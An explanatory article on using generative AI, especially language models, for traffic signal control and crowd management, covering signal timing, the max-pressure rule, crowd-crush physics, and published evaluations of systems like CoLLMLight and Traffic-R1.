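# Generative AI in city traffic and crowd management: safety, reliability and accountability

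## How cities control traffic signals and manage crowds

Generative AI in city traffic and crowd management means using language models, and other models that produce new text, images, plans or simulated movements, to time traffic signals, redirect vehicles, forecast crowds and advise control room staff. Cities already do all of this with older tools. A controller in a roadside cabinet runs a timing plan or reacts to detectors, and stewards, barriers and entry limits keep a festival crowd from packing too tightly. Any generative model has to work with these existing systems, and the harm a wrong output can do depends largely on where in them the model is used. Much of the published evidence on these models comes from simulations, or from the developers and agencies that run the systems.

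### The vocabulary of signal timing

The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), an American reference for traffic engineers, divides the equipment at an intersection into detectors, cabinet equipment and displays. Detectors in the pavement or above the road sense vehicles and bicycles, while pedestrians usually press a button. The controller, a small computer in the cabinet, applies its timing plan to these inputs and switches the displays between red, yellow and green.

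A movement is one path through the intersection, such as straight on from the south or left from the east. A phase is a set of movements that receive green together because their paths do not conflict, or conflict only under give-way rules, as when a left-turning driver waits for a gap in oncoming traffic. (American controllers use the word more narrowly: the National Academies define a phase as a timing unit for one or more movements, and two such units can run side by side.)

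Most timing plans consist mainly of a cycle length, splits and offsets. The cycle length is the time one full sequence of phases takes. A split is the part of the cycle given to one phase, including the yellow and the short all-red period after its green. The offset is the delay between a reference time on a shared clock and the start of the main green at an intersection. If two signals are 400 metres apart on a street where traffic moves at 50 km/h, an offset difference of about 29 seconds lets a group of cars released by one signal reach the next on green. The *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (Caltrans, 2026), the state transport department's manual for signs and signals, recommends coordinating signals within half a mile of each other on a major route.

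A 90-second signal cycle with two phases might give one phase 45 seconds of green and the other 35, with the remaining 10 seconds going to yellow and all-red. A lane's saturation flow is the number of vehicles an hour it can discharge while its signal stays green. With a saturation flow of 1,800, a lane that has green for half of the cycle can pass 900 vehicles an hour. If more than 900 arrive an hour, the queue grows with every cycle. When the queue blocks the intersection behind it, which engineers call spillback, it also traps drivers who weren't trying to use the overloaded road.

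Shortening the cycle from 90 to 60 seconds would not help much, because the 10 seconds of changeover would then take up a sixth of the time instead of a ninth. Every method of signal control has to balance the capacity lost by switching often against the longer waits on side streets caused by switching rarely.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time control repeats the same signal intervals regardless of traffic. But most fixed-time controllers store several plans, with different cycles, splits and offsets for different parts of the day, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Engineers prepare these plans in advance from traffic counts, so how well a plan works depends on how closely current traffic matches those counts.

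Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors, so a car waiting on a side street registers a call for its phase. When that phase begins, the light stays green for at least a minimum time, after which each newly detected vehicle restarts a short timer. The green ends when the timer runs out, or when the phase reaches its maximum length while someone is waiting on a conflicting movement. Many intersections are only partly actuated, with detectors on the minor road alone and the major road kept green the rest of the time.

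Adaptive control continuously adjusts signal timings to measured traffic. SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique), which British researchers described in 1982, is among the oldest such systems. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the Australian system SCATS because both gather detector data from across a network, adjust the coordinated timings, and send the new settings back to the local controllers. According to the review, a central design needs more communication and computing as the network grows, and a failure at the centre can disrupt adaptive coordination over a large area.

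According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City region's planning council, operators in some traffic management centres can switch to a different signal plan when there is a crash or roadworks. In more advanced systems, a computer chooses the plan using data from detectors at strategic points. Computers were choosing signal plans well before anyone proposed a language model for the job, so a new model is an alternative to these methods as well as to a fixed timetable.

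### The max-pressure rule

Adaptive control can also do without a centre. Max pressure is a rule that each intersection computes for itself from the queues on its own approaches and on the roads immediately beyond. It comes from radio engineering, where Tassiulas and Ephremides proposed it in 1992 for deciding which links in a network should send their waiting packets. Two groups adapted it to traffic signals independently, in 2012 and 2013. In words, the pressure of a phase is the sum, over its movements, of saturation flow times the queue before the intersection minus the queue after it. Al Asif and colleagues give the standard form, in which turning shares weight the queue after:

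$$P_\phi = \sum_{(l,m)\in\phi} c_{lm}\left(x_{lm} - \sum_{p} r_{mp}\,x_{mp}\right)$$

Here $(l,m)$ is a movement from road $l$ to road $m$, $c_{lm}$ is its saturation flow and $x_{lm}$ is the number of vehicles waiting to make it. The inner sum adds up the queues at the end of road $m$, one for each onward road $p$, weighted by the share $r_{mp}$ of drivers who go that way. At every update, the controller computes $P_\phi$ for all phases and gives green to the phase with the largest value for a set interval.

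Suppose an intersection has four movements in two phases, and each movement can discharge one vehicle every two seconds.

| Movement | Phase | Saturation flow (vehicles per second) | Queue before | Queue after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | North–south | 0.5 | 24 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Southbound | North–south | 0.5 | 16 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Eastbound | East–west | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 4.5 |
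| Westbound | East–west | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 1.5 |

The eastbound "queue after" of 3 might come from a road where half the drivers go straight on into a queue of 4, a quarter turn left into a queue of 2, and a quarter turn right into another queue of 2 (0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 3). East–west gets the green because its pressure is 6, while north–south has a pressure of 4. A rule that served the longest queue would have given the green to north–south, where forty vehicles are waiting, compared with twenty east–west. Max pressure favours east–west because the roads beyond it are emptier. Pressure also depends on saturation flow, so if the eastbound approach had two lanes and discharged vehicles twice as fast, its contribution would be 9.

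*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) describes a simpler version, which subtracts the number of vehicles on the outgoing lanes from the number on the incoming lanes. In the example, this gives 8 against 12 and the same winner, but the two versions can give different results when lanes differ in capacity. Researchers call both versions max pressure, so a claim that a new method "beats max pressure" depends partly on which version it was compared with.

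*Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) points out that a pressure close to zero can mean either that few vehicles are waiting or that many are waiting and the road ahead has no room for them.

The basic rule also ignores the space that queues take up, so it assumes a road can always accept another vehicle. Suppose that all northbound traffic in the example continues into a single queue of 22 vehicles, on a road that holds exactly 22. No northbound vehicle can move forward, yet the northbound movement still contributes +1.0. Later versions correct this by dividing each queue by the capacity of its road. If the northbound approach holds 40 vehicles, the bracket becomes 24/40 − 22/22, or −0.4, and the movement no longer counts in favor of a green light.

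The rule needs a separate count for each turning movement, which is hard to get where one lane serves both straight and turning traffic. It also assumes that the share of drivers making each turn is stable, but these shares change when a crash sends drivers looking for another route. However, it does not need a forecast or a central computer, and Varaiya proved in 2013 that, under idealised assumptions, it keeps queues bounded whenever any signal plan could.

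### Protections in the signal cabinet

Whatever software picks the phase, several protections limit how the lights can change. The minimum green keeps a phase from switching on and off faster than drivers expect. The yellow warns that green is ending. The Delaware Administrative Code recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds, with longer times on faster roads. California bases its minimum on the speed that 85 per cent of free-flowing drivers stay at or below. If the yellow and the all-red period that follows it are together too short, some drivers can neither stop in time nor clear the intersection before the cross traffic starts.

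The all-red period, which American manuals call the red clearance interval, gives the last vehicles time to leave the intersection. Caltrans' *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) permits an approaching emergency vehicle, such as a fire engine, to trigger a green light and end a pedestrian "walk" signal early, but forbids shortening the yellow during the change to that green.

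The malfunction monitor is a separate piece of hardware that checks the electrical outputs to the lamps. If it detects an unsafe combination, it overrides the controller and sets every signal head flashing, according to MARC. Some monitors also check for faults other than conflicting greens. In the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012), technicians work through a sheet of the intersection's conflicting movements. On monitors with the additional checks, they also step rapidly through yellow and red to test the minimum-clearance check, and apply voltage to the green and yellow of the same phase at once.

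Flashing is a fallback, a simpler mode that a system enters when a component fails. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires each signal's independent flasher to keep working even if both the controller and the monitor are removed. Under the same rules, a scheduled change to flashing must wait for a suitable point in the cycle, but the monitor can start flashing at any moment. Nearly all green lights then go dark. The major road normally flashes yellow (proceed with caution) and the other approaches flash red (stop, then go when clear), or every approach flashes red.

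If a generative model outputs "northbound and eastbound green", a properly configured controller has no such phase to run. If a fault lit both greens anyway, the monitor would force the signals to flash. The cabinet guards best against collisions from conflicting greens, which are the failure people tend to imagine first.

The monitor checks the lamps, though, and has no information about the road. It will allow a steady green towards a street blocked by a stalled lorry, a green that feeds vehicles into a queue already close to spillback, or a plan that leaves a side street on red for as long as the controller's settings permit. A model can therefore do a good deal of damage without triggering any of these protections, mostly by causing congestion, long waits and blocked ambulances. Flashing signals also cause delays, because an intersection where every driver must stop and take turns carries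 far less traffic than one with working signals.

### Density, flow and crowd crushes

Managing a crowd involves similar arithmetic. Crowd density is the number of people per square metre. Flow is the number who pass a line each second, and it equals density times walking speed times the width of the passage:

$$Q = \rho\, v\, w$$

A crowded lane can carry fewer people per second than a less crowded one, because people slow down when they have less space to step into. If a lane is 3 metres wide and holds 2 people per square metre, all walking at 1 metre per second, 6 people pass each second. If density doubled to 4 people per square metre and speed dropped to 0.4 metres per second, 4.8 people would pass each second.

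Crowd density can rise quickly at a narrow point. If 6 people a second arrive at a gate that lets only 4 through, 120 extra people collect in front of it within a minute. If they all stand in the last 20 metres of the lane, an area of 60 square metres, the density there rises from 2 people per square metre to 4. Most of them cannot see the gate, and those at the back have no reason to stop walking.

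In a crowd crush, people stand so close together that they lose control of their movement and may be unable to breathe. Outlook India explained how this happens after at least 19 people died at a Kolkata festival in 2026. At high density, a push travels from body to body, and someone shoved from behind presses on the person in front without meaning to. The article draws on a study by Dirk Helbing and Pratik Mukerji of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Germany, which found that a crush can develop without deliberate pushing or bad intentions. It also cites a 2014 guide by India's National Disaster Management Authority, which names compressive asphyxia as historically the most common cause of death in crowd disasters. This is pressure on the chest that prevents breathing, and it can kill people while they are still standing. Headlines usually call these events "stampedes", which suggests that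 people panicked and trampled others. The choice of word affects whether investigators focus on the crowd's behaviour or on gates, the width of passages and who could have stopped people from coming in.

Helbing, who studies crowds at ETH Zurich, explained in the Hindustan Times' *How crowds turn deadly* that pushes in a crowd add up along "force chains", which shift direction unpredictably until somebody stumbles. The fall opens a hole, and the people around it, still pushed from behind but no longer supported in front, fall in and pile up on those below. Video analysis of the 2006 Hajj crush, which killed 362 people, showed the crowd going from steady walking to stop-and-go waves and then to turbulence, with people jostled in all directions.

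A common rule of thumb in crowd safety is that this danger starts at roughly 4 to 5 people per square metre. There is no sharp threshold, and specialists use different figures. A team at the Indian Institute of Science that studied the 2016 Kumbh Mela, a mass pilgrimage in Ujjain, recommended limiting density to 6 or 7 people per square metre. The team also found that speed and density varied along the procession, with bottlenecks at the dense spots, so the average density across a site can be acceptable while the density in one part is not. Helbing writes that average speed, variation in speed, and whether the space is constrained or short of exits also matter.

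The standard measures all keep demand below capacity at the tightest point. Organisers work out what each gate, stairway and lane can carry, because a large venue may have a narrow access lane. They meter entry by admitting people in limited numbers or at set times, and keep the rest in holding areas away from the congested entrance. One-way routes and separate exits prevent opposing streams from meeting. Announcements also need care, because sending everyone to the same exit creates a new bottleneck. At the Hajj, after Helbing's analysis, the Saudi authorities enlarged the pillars at which pilgrims throw stones, designed another access route and imposed a schedule, none of which depends on live monitoring.

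### Kinds of model that vendors sell as "AI"

Traffic and crowd management products labelled "AI" often combine quite different components. These components fail in different ways, so evidence about one is of little use in judging another.

Camera analytics turn video into counts, speeds, densities or alerts. The underlying model classifies what is in the picture and does not generate new content. Its errors are miscounts, which can happen when rain blurs the lens or when heads hide one another in dense crowds, where accurate counts matter most.

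A forecasting model predicts a number, such as how many vehicles will be on a ramp or how many people will be in a square in 15 minutes. Staff can easily check its accuracy on ordinary days by comparing its predictions with the actual counts. Its accuracy on rare days is harder to check because there are few past examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward such as shorter queues. For traffic signals, this produces a policy that uses queue measurements to choose a signal phase. The policy can become very good at controlling simulated traffic, but real streets will differ from the simulator. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The reward is also a weak point, because a policy trained only to cut average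 delay may leave a few drivers waiting a very long time.

A language model is a generative model, meaning one that produces new material. It is trained on text and answers written prompts. In traffic and crowd management, the prompt describes queues, incidents or crowd reports, and the answer may be a signal phase to serve, a changed setting or a briefing for staff. Other generative models produce simulated trajectories of vehicles or pedestrians, which planners can run in a digital twin, a computer model of a real place that they update with data from that place and use to test plans. Language models are appealing because they accept information that queue counters do not register, such as a police message about a closed bridge. Their characteristic error is hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or does not fit the input. An invented road closure is harder to spot than a camera's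 miscount, because it reads just like a real one, while staff can check the count against the picture.

These types of system overlap. Developers can train a language model further by reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator, and a control-room assistant may write its text using figures from camera analytics and a forecast. It therefore helps to ask which component of a product produces the output that is used on the street, and whether the published tests covered that component.

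### Four levels of authority

The same language model can hold very different amounts of power over a street, and proposals fall roughly into four levels.

1. The model chooses the signals. It receives a description of the queues and names the next phase or its duration, and the controller carries that out within its minimum greens and clearance times. For a crowd, the equivalent would be a model that closes a gate or changes the direction signs by itself.

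2. The model adjusts an existing controller. Max pressure, SCOOT or an actuated plan goes on making the second-by-second decisions, while the model changes a weight, a limit or a target every so often, or steps in only under unusual conditions.

3. The model advises a person. It summarises reports, drafts a diversion plan or suggests holding back the next trainload of visitors, and an operator (someone in the control room who can approve, change or override what the system does) decides whether to act.

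4. The model plays no part in live operation. Simple rules, enough physical capacity and trained staff do the work. Planners might still use a generative model months earlier to invent scenarios for a drill, with time to throw out the bad ones.

The protections in the traffic signal cabinet stay in place at all four levels. Crowd management has no equivalent of the malfunction monitor. If a wrong message directs people into a full lane, only the barriers and the stewards at the entrance can stop them.

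## The case for letting a language model choose the signals

Researchers have trained signal controllers by reinforcement learning for years, but few cities have used one on real streets. One reason is that a controller trained on one set of roads often does badly on another. Supporters of language models argue that a model with general knowledge from text should cope better with unfamiliar roads. It needs no retraining for each intersection, can take in a sentence about a fire engine approaching from the west, and writes out a reason for every choice. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Jonnala et al., 2025) reports that researchers first proposed language models as assistants to traffic engineers, and only later as controllers that choose the signal phase themselves.

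### Reinforcement-learning controllers on unfamiliar roads

A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator cannot distinguish patterns that hold for traffic in general from patterns specific to the simulated network.

Yuan, Lai and Liu (2026), in *CoLLMLight*, trained nine reinforcement-learning controllers on synthetic traffic in a grid of 16 intersections. They then ran the controllers, without further training, on traffic datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou in China and from Manhattan's Upper East Side. The baselines included max pressure, the simple rule that compares queues before and after the intersection. All nine controllers produced longer average travel times than max pressure in Jinan and Hangzhou, and seven of the nine did in each of the two Manhattan datasets. DuaLight had the shortest travel time of all on the training grid, but in Hangzhou its vehicles took 558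 seconds on average, compared with 325 under max pressure.

One objection is that a city can train a controller for its own roads. On the synthetic grid, six of the nine reinforcement-learning controllers had shorter travel times than CoLLMLight, Yuan and colleagues' language model system. Another of the nine, Advanced-CoLight, averaged 393 seconds in Jinan in their transfer test. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 268 seconds for the same controller on the same Jinan traffic, presumably after training it there. That is level with CoLLMLight's own result. Both teams report 273.2 seconds for max pressure on this dataset, so their simulations appear to match.

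The case for language models depends more on the work of training controllers locally than on any limit to what reinforcement learning can do. A city that trains its own controllers needs a good simulator of each network, and has to repeat the work when the roads or the traffic change. This is a serious objection to local training in a city with thousands of signals.

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that reinforcement-learning controllers transfer badly, but I would put little weight on its figures for these baselines.

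The tables give two travel times for each of five controllers on each of five datasets, one after transfer and one after training on the dataset itself. In 24 of the 25 cases, the two figures differ by a whole number of seconds. CoLight, for example, has 472.44 and 272.44 seconds on one Jinan dataset, and 450.41 and 250.41 on another. Separate simulation runs would almost never produce matching decimals this often, and the tables come with no explanation.

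### From lane counts to a green light

Software first turns detector measurements into text that a language model can read. In CoLLMLight, the prompt gives four values for each lane: the number of queued vehicles, the number still moving, the average wait and the share of the lane that vehicles occupy. It also describes the intersection, sets out some rules and lists the available phases. The model writes a short analysis and names one phase. A program extracts that name from the answer and passes it on, and the process repeats 30 seconds later.

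The list has four phases: straight-on traffic from east and west, left turns from east and west, and the same two for north and south. None gives a green light to conflicting traffic. The engineers who wrote the list built in this protection, and it would work equally well if the software picked phases at random. The software still has to handle answers that name no valid phase. Guo and colleagues record these failures as hallucinations, have a stronger model write a corrected answer, and train the first model on the pair.

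Yuan and colleagues work through one decision from their Manhattan simulation. Thirty-six vehicles were waiting to go straight on from the north, and another 36 from the west. One of the lanes beyond the northern queue was full, while the road beyond the western queue was almost empty. CoLLMLight chose east–west. Before the extra training that turned it into CoLLMLight, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model chose north–south, which would have pushed more vehicles towards the full lane.

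Max pressure would very probably have chosen east–west too, because the queues were equal and only the western one had room ahead of it. The example therefore shows that training improved the language model, but not that solving the problem required a language model.

*LLMLight* (2023) is an early system of this kind. According to Zou and colleagues, a smaller language model is trained to imitate both the actions of a reinforcement-learning controller and GPT-4's explanations of those actions. The smaller model may therefore inherit the controller's weaknesses. LLMLight also treats each intersection separately, so it can release a long queue into congestion at a neighbouring intersection.

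### CoLLMLight's slow analysis and fast decisions

CoLLMLight adds information about neighbouring intersections to the prompt, along with the last few signal choices and what happened after them. Analysing this longer prompt takes too long for signal control, so Yuan and colleagues split the work into two parts.

A slow process analyzes recent traffic, identifies lanes that are filling up, and writes conditional advice, such as "serve north–south if the road beyond it is clear". When the next decision is due, a fast process reads the latest stored advice and fresh lane counts, then selects a signal phase. It can depart from the advice if the traffic has changed since.

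On a server with two graphics processors, the fast process took about 1 second for one intersection and 2.5 seconds for a batch of ten. Both times fit within a normal yellow light. LLMLight, which does all its analysis at the moment of decision, took 3.6 seconds for one intersection and 5.1 seconds for ten. Yuan and colleagues estimate that running CoLLMLight through a commercial service would cost about $0.27 per intersection per day.

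Ordinary software first ranks the four phases by how much waiting time each should save, and the fast prompt also includes this ranking. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should take the top-ranked phase if the neighbouring roads hardly matter. At a quiet intersection, the language model may therefore do little more than repeat the software's result.

Training had two stages. First, GPT-4o wrote several analyses of different lengths for each simulated situation. Yuan and colleagues kept the shortest one that led to the best long-term result, and trained the small model to imitate it. In the second stage they used reinforcement learning. The simulator tried every phase, and the model earned +1 for naming the one that led to the shortest average queue in the long run and −1 for any other. The slow analysis had its own reward:

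$$R_{\text{analysis}} = R_{\text{decision}}\left[\beta\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)+(1-\beta)\,U\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{decision}}$ is the +1 or −1, $L$ is the length of the analysis, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $U$ is 1 if the analysis was useful and 0 if not. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. After a correct decision, a useful analysis of half the maximum length earns 0.75, and a useless one of the same length earns 0.25. A wrong decision makes both values negative.

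$U$ is a weak check on quality because the model itself labels the analysis as useful or not. The +1 also depends entirely on CityFlow, the open-source traffic simulator that Yuan and colleagues used. If CityFlow simulates driver behaviour in a blocked intersection inaccurately, the model learns the same errors.

### Results in four simulated datasets

The table gives average travel times, in seconds, from Yuan and colleagues' tests, each of which covered one hour of traffic. For each dataset, the reinforcement-learning column shows only the best of the nine transferred controllers.

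| Dataset | Intersections | Vehicles | Max pressure | Best reinforcement learning | LLMLight | CoLLMLight | CoLLMLight's reduction against max pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 1 | 196 | 11,058 | 1223.3 | 1037.9 | 1187.4 | 1000.4 | 18% |
| New York 2 | 196 | 16,337 | 1566.8 | 1428.9 | 1599.4 | 1345.1 | 14% |
| Jinan | 12 | 4,365 | 273.2 | 310.2 | 268.6 | 267.9 | 2% |
| Hangzhou | 16 | 2,983 | 325.3 | 327.2 | 312.0 | 308.5 | 5% |

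The New York results are the best evidence for this view. CoLLMLight saved almost four minutes a trip on average, even though it was trained on a small artificial grid that looks nothing like Manhattan. On a larger Manhattan network of 1,176 intersections, travel time was 14 per cent lower than under max pressure. When Yuan and colleagues removed the slow analysis, CoLLMLight lost between 60 and 70 per cent of its lead over max pressure in the two New York datasets. This suggests that much of the lead there comes from information about neighbouring roads.

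One transferred reinforcement-learning controller, Advanced-CoLight, came within 4 per cent of CoLLMLight in New York 1 and within 6 per cent in New York 2, but did far worse than max pressure in Jinan and Hangzhou. That inconsistency matters to a city choosing a controller, because it could not know in advance which kind of network its own streets resemble.

In Jinan the saving was 5 seconds on a trip of four and a half minutes. LLMLight did almost as well, and removing the slow analysis made no meaningful difference. In Hangzhou the saving was 17 seconds, and a model that considers one intersection at a time again achieved nearly all of it.

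Yuan and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But max pressure gave the same result every time, which means the traffic was the same in every run. The repeats therefore measure randomness in the learned models, not day-to-day variation in traffic. The New York traffic is a reconstruction from taxi trips.

The published tests mention neither pedestrians nor incidents. The prompt counts only vehicles, the reward depends only on vehicle queues, and right turns are always allowed, with nobody crossing the side road. Real signals must give people enough time to cross, which limits how freely a controller can switch phases. A crash or closed lane would also change how many vehicles can get through on a green light. Neither omission is unusual in this field, but a saving of 2 to 5 per cent could easily disappear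 once the signals have to allow time for pedestrians.

### How strong a rival max pressure was

The tests used the basic form of max pressure, which ignores road capacity. That omission does most harm in a crowded network of short blocks, which is also where CoLLMLight gained most. CoLLMLight's prompt makes it the model's first priority never to release traffic into a lane that is nearly full. Capacity-adjusted versions of max pressure apply a similar rule with a line of arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues did not test any of these versions, so their results don't show how much of the New York gain requires a language model.

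The length of the green also matters. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations, every green lasted 30 seconds under both max pressure and CoLLMLight, and CoLLMLight averaged 268 seconds in Jinan and 309 in Hangzhou. Zou and colleagues used the same traffic with 15-second greens, and their max pressure averaged 246 and 290 seconds. If the two setups are otherwise alike, letting max pressure decide twice as often saves more time than replacing it with a language model.

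Guo and colleagues found a similar effect when they let controllers choose how long each green lasted, up to 40 seconds. Their language model system, HeraldLight, cut the Jinan average to 221 seconds, while DynamicLight, a reinforcement-learning controller with the same freedom but no language model, reached 222. Relying on one average can also mislead. On the busier Hangzhou dataset, HeraldLight had the shortest average travel time of any method, at 298 seconds, but vehicles waited an average of 120 seconds, compared with 71 under max pressure.

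CoLLMLight also did worse than max pressure on four of five datasets when Zou and colleagues trained and tested it with 15-second greens. This does not refute the original result, because they were promoting a competing system and CoLLMLight was designed around longer greens. But CoLLMLight has beaten max pressure on every dataset only in its own developers' tests.

### General knowledge and newer models

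The claim that language models bring useful general knowledge has some independent support. Guo and colleagues tested general-purpose models on five datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou. On all five, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced travel times 2 to 4 per cent shorter than those under max pressure, which is a respectable result for a model that wasn't designed to run traffic lights.

Other models did very badly at the same task. Hunyuan-Lite, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, produced average travel times of 810 to 1,300 seconds on these datasets, while picking phases at random gave 524 to 606. A fluent model can evidently follow a consistent but harmful pattern, such as giving the same street a green light again and again. Each model therefore needs its own test, and a city would have to repeat it whenever a supplier replaced the model in a product.

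The general-purpose models in these comparisons are now old. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025, while Guo and colleagues and Zou and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and other models of that period. A more capable model might do better with the same prompt, especially in a network like Manhattan's, where Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the version with 8 billion by 4 to 6 per cent. In Jinan, though, traffic was slower under the larger version than under either the smaller one or max pressure. A better model may have little room to improve on an easy network, because it has only four phases to choose from and the green time is fixed.

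### Unstable training and OracleTSC

Training a language model on traffic is harder than training it on mathematics problems, where every answer is right or wrong. *OracleTSC* (Jacob, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of unstable training. Most phase changes make queues only slightly better or worse, and the effect may show up several decisions later, so the reward barely separates good choices from mediocre ones. The model also analyses the same traffic differently when asked repeatedly, which leads it to choose different phases. Jacob and colleagues found that longer analyses did not fix this.

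To address weak rewards, they subtract a fixed amount, called a hurdle, from every reward. With a hurdle of 3, choices that earn 1 and 6 points receive −2 and +3, so training discourages the mediocre choice instead of mildly encouraging it. For the second problem, they sample several answers to the same prompt and give a higher reward when the answers agree on a phase. Agreement makes the controller predictable, but the answers can also agree on the wrong phase, so the traffic reward is still needed to correct the model.

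With these changes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut travel time by 75 per cent and queues by 67 per cent in simulation, compared with the same model before training. The untrained model was evidently a poor controller, so the figures do not show how the trained one would perform against max pressure. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the best reinforcement-learning controllers remain strong on several benchmarks, and say they aim to improve controllers that give reasons for their decisions. They also report 17 per cent lower travel time and 39 per cent shorter queues at a second intersection with a different layout, without further training.

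*ProcessLight* (2026) addresses another weakness in the usual reward. If a model misreads a queue but happens to choose the right phase, training reinforces the misreading along with the choice, so a model with good travel times may have learned some bad reasoning. ProcessLight breaks each decision into steps and checks each step against the traffic data.

### Traffic-R1 on real streets

Traffic-R1 is the only system in this group claimed to be in live use. It is a small language model with 3 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Its developers include staff of PCITECH, a Chinese technology company.

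LLMLight copies a reinforcement-learning controller, which Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid when training their model, Traffic-R1. For each of 3,000 traffic situations, a base model suggested a phase, a simulator tested it, and two human experts reviewed it and replaced it if they disagreed. Traffic-R1 then produced several answers per situation and earned a reward for matching the approved phase in the required format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average. Ignoring formatting, if two of eight answers match, those two score +0.75 and the other six −0.25. The experts supplied no reasoning, so the model had to develop its own.

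In a second stage, the model controlled a simulated grid of 16 intersections, with a reward based on queues and waiting times. Zou and colleagues divided the reward for a whole sequence of decisions equally among its steps. This kept the computation manageable, but a poor choice in a good sequence received the same reward as the choices that made up for it. Neighbouring intersections took turns to act, in a chessboard pattern, so that one could send a written message before the next decided.

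Another team, Guo and colleagues, has tested the result, at least in simulation. They found that travel times under Traffic-R1 were 1 to 5 per cent shorter than under max pressure on all five of their Jinan and Hangzhou datasets.

In the version published at ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing, Zou and colleagues state that on real streets the model manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers a day, shortens average queues by more than 5 per cent and halves operators' workload. According to an appendix to the 2025 version, the system covers ten connected intersections in the central business district of a large, unnamed Chinese city.

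They compared it with manual control over six weeks, switching every week and measuring queues on weekday evenings from 16:00 to 19:30. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9.3 per cent), and the maximum queue fell by 4.4 per cent. Staff time dropped from more than two hours a day to a little over half an hour.

Alternating weeks is a sensible design because a gradual change in traffic affects both methods about equally. But each method ran on at most 15 evenings, and Zou and colleagues do not report how much queues varied between evenings. A few rainy days or a large event could explain part of the difference. They also did not compare the model with max pressure or any other automatic controller on these streets, so the trial cannot show whether a cheaper system would have done as well.

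Traffic-R1 has limited authority over the signals. Zou and colleagues write that regulation and safety requirements make fully automatic control infeasible. For everyday traffic, a separate forecasting model uses 30 days of data to predict the next day's flows. Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a signal timing plan, which experts at the traffic authority must approve before it takes effect. Traffic-R1 adjusts signals live only during incidents, under expert supervision.

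In routine operation, Traffic-R1 is therefore an adviser. Its plans are fixed the day before, so they are more like an engineer's timetable than a choice of phase every 15 or 30 seconds. The shorter queues reflect the forecast, the new cameras and radar, and the experts' corrections as well as the language model. They are some evidence that this combination can save staff time, but very little evidence for letting a language model choose the signals. No independent evaluation of the deployment appears to have been published, and outsiders would struggle to carry one out without knowing which city it is in.

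## The case for a language model that only adjusts an existing controller

Max pressure relies on each lane's saturation flow, which engineers usually enter in advance from experience. When a crash closes the road, that value is wrong. Cars pile up behind the blockage, the longer queue raises the pressure, and the controller keeps giving green to traffic that cannot move.

*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) says that cities typically respond by sending a police officer to run the signal by hand, which is slow and ties up staff. It proposes that a language model instead read the incident report and correct the number, while a conventional controller continues to make every switching decision.

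There are three objections to letting the language model choose the signal phases itself. A city would have to replace or upgrade a lot of working equipment, language models are too slow for a task that needs a response in under a second, and a hallucination could give a green light to a blocked approach.

Speed is a weaker objection to letting a language model pick signal phases than it seems, since CoLLMLight's fast process answered in about a second and each green light lasted 30 seconds. Hallucination is a stronger objection because the model can make an error at every decision. A model that only edits lane settings should have fewer chances to make one, since it should have nothing to change on an ordinary day.

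Adjusting the existing controller rather than replacing it also keeps its advantages. *EvoSignal* (2026) lists these as explicit rules, modest computing needs and, for some pressure-based methods, a guarantee of stable queues. Max pressure's guarantee assumes correct saturation flows. After a crash, a language model can update those values to match road conditions, but it undermines the guarantee if it gets them wrong.

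Some evidence suggests that language models can understand incident reports. Zou and colleagues wrote 200 short descriptions from the records of traffic departments and noted what the staff had done in each case. DeepSeek-R1 chose the same action as the staff 93 per cent of the time and Traffic-R1 85 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. LLMLight matched the staff in only 42 per cent of cases, so not every model trained for traffic has this ability. The researchers had tidied the descriptions, and a real first report from a crash may be much messier.

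### From an incident report to a lane weight

Max pressure gives each movement a weight that represents its saturation flow, and this weight is the number to correct. Wei and colleagues describe the following procedure.

1. The system receives a short description of the incident, giving its time, location and type, such as a car accident in lane 1 of the western approach.

2. It searches a database for past incidents with a similar description. Each entry records an incident, its effect on traffic, and the matching change to the controller. A second search finds entries with the same effect but a different cause, because roadworks and a crash can both close a lane. This technique of adding looked-up material to a prompt is known as retrieval-augmented generation.

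3. The language model gets the description, the retrieved cases, the layout of the intersection and step-by-step instructions. It identifies the affected lanes and writes a new weight for each, with its reasoning.

4. A second call to a language model checks the answer. It asks whether the stated effect on capacity makes sense, whether the weights changed in the right direction and by enough, and whether only the affected lanes changed. The answer passes only if all three checks pass.

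5. The system adds the new case to the database, along with the verdict and the checker's comments.

6. The controller calculates pressures with the new weights and chooses the phases. Each green lasts between 15 and 45 seconds and each yellow lasts 3, whatever the language model writes.

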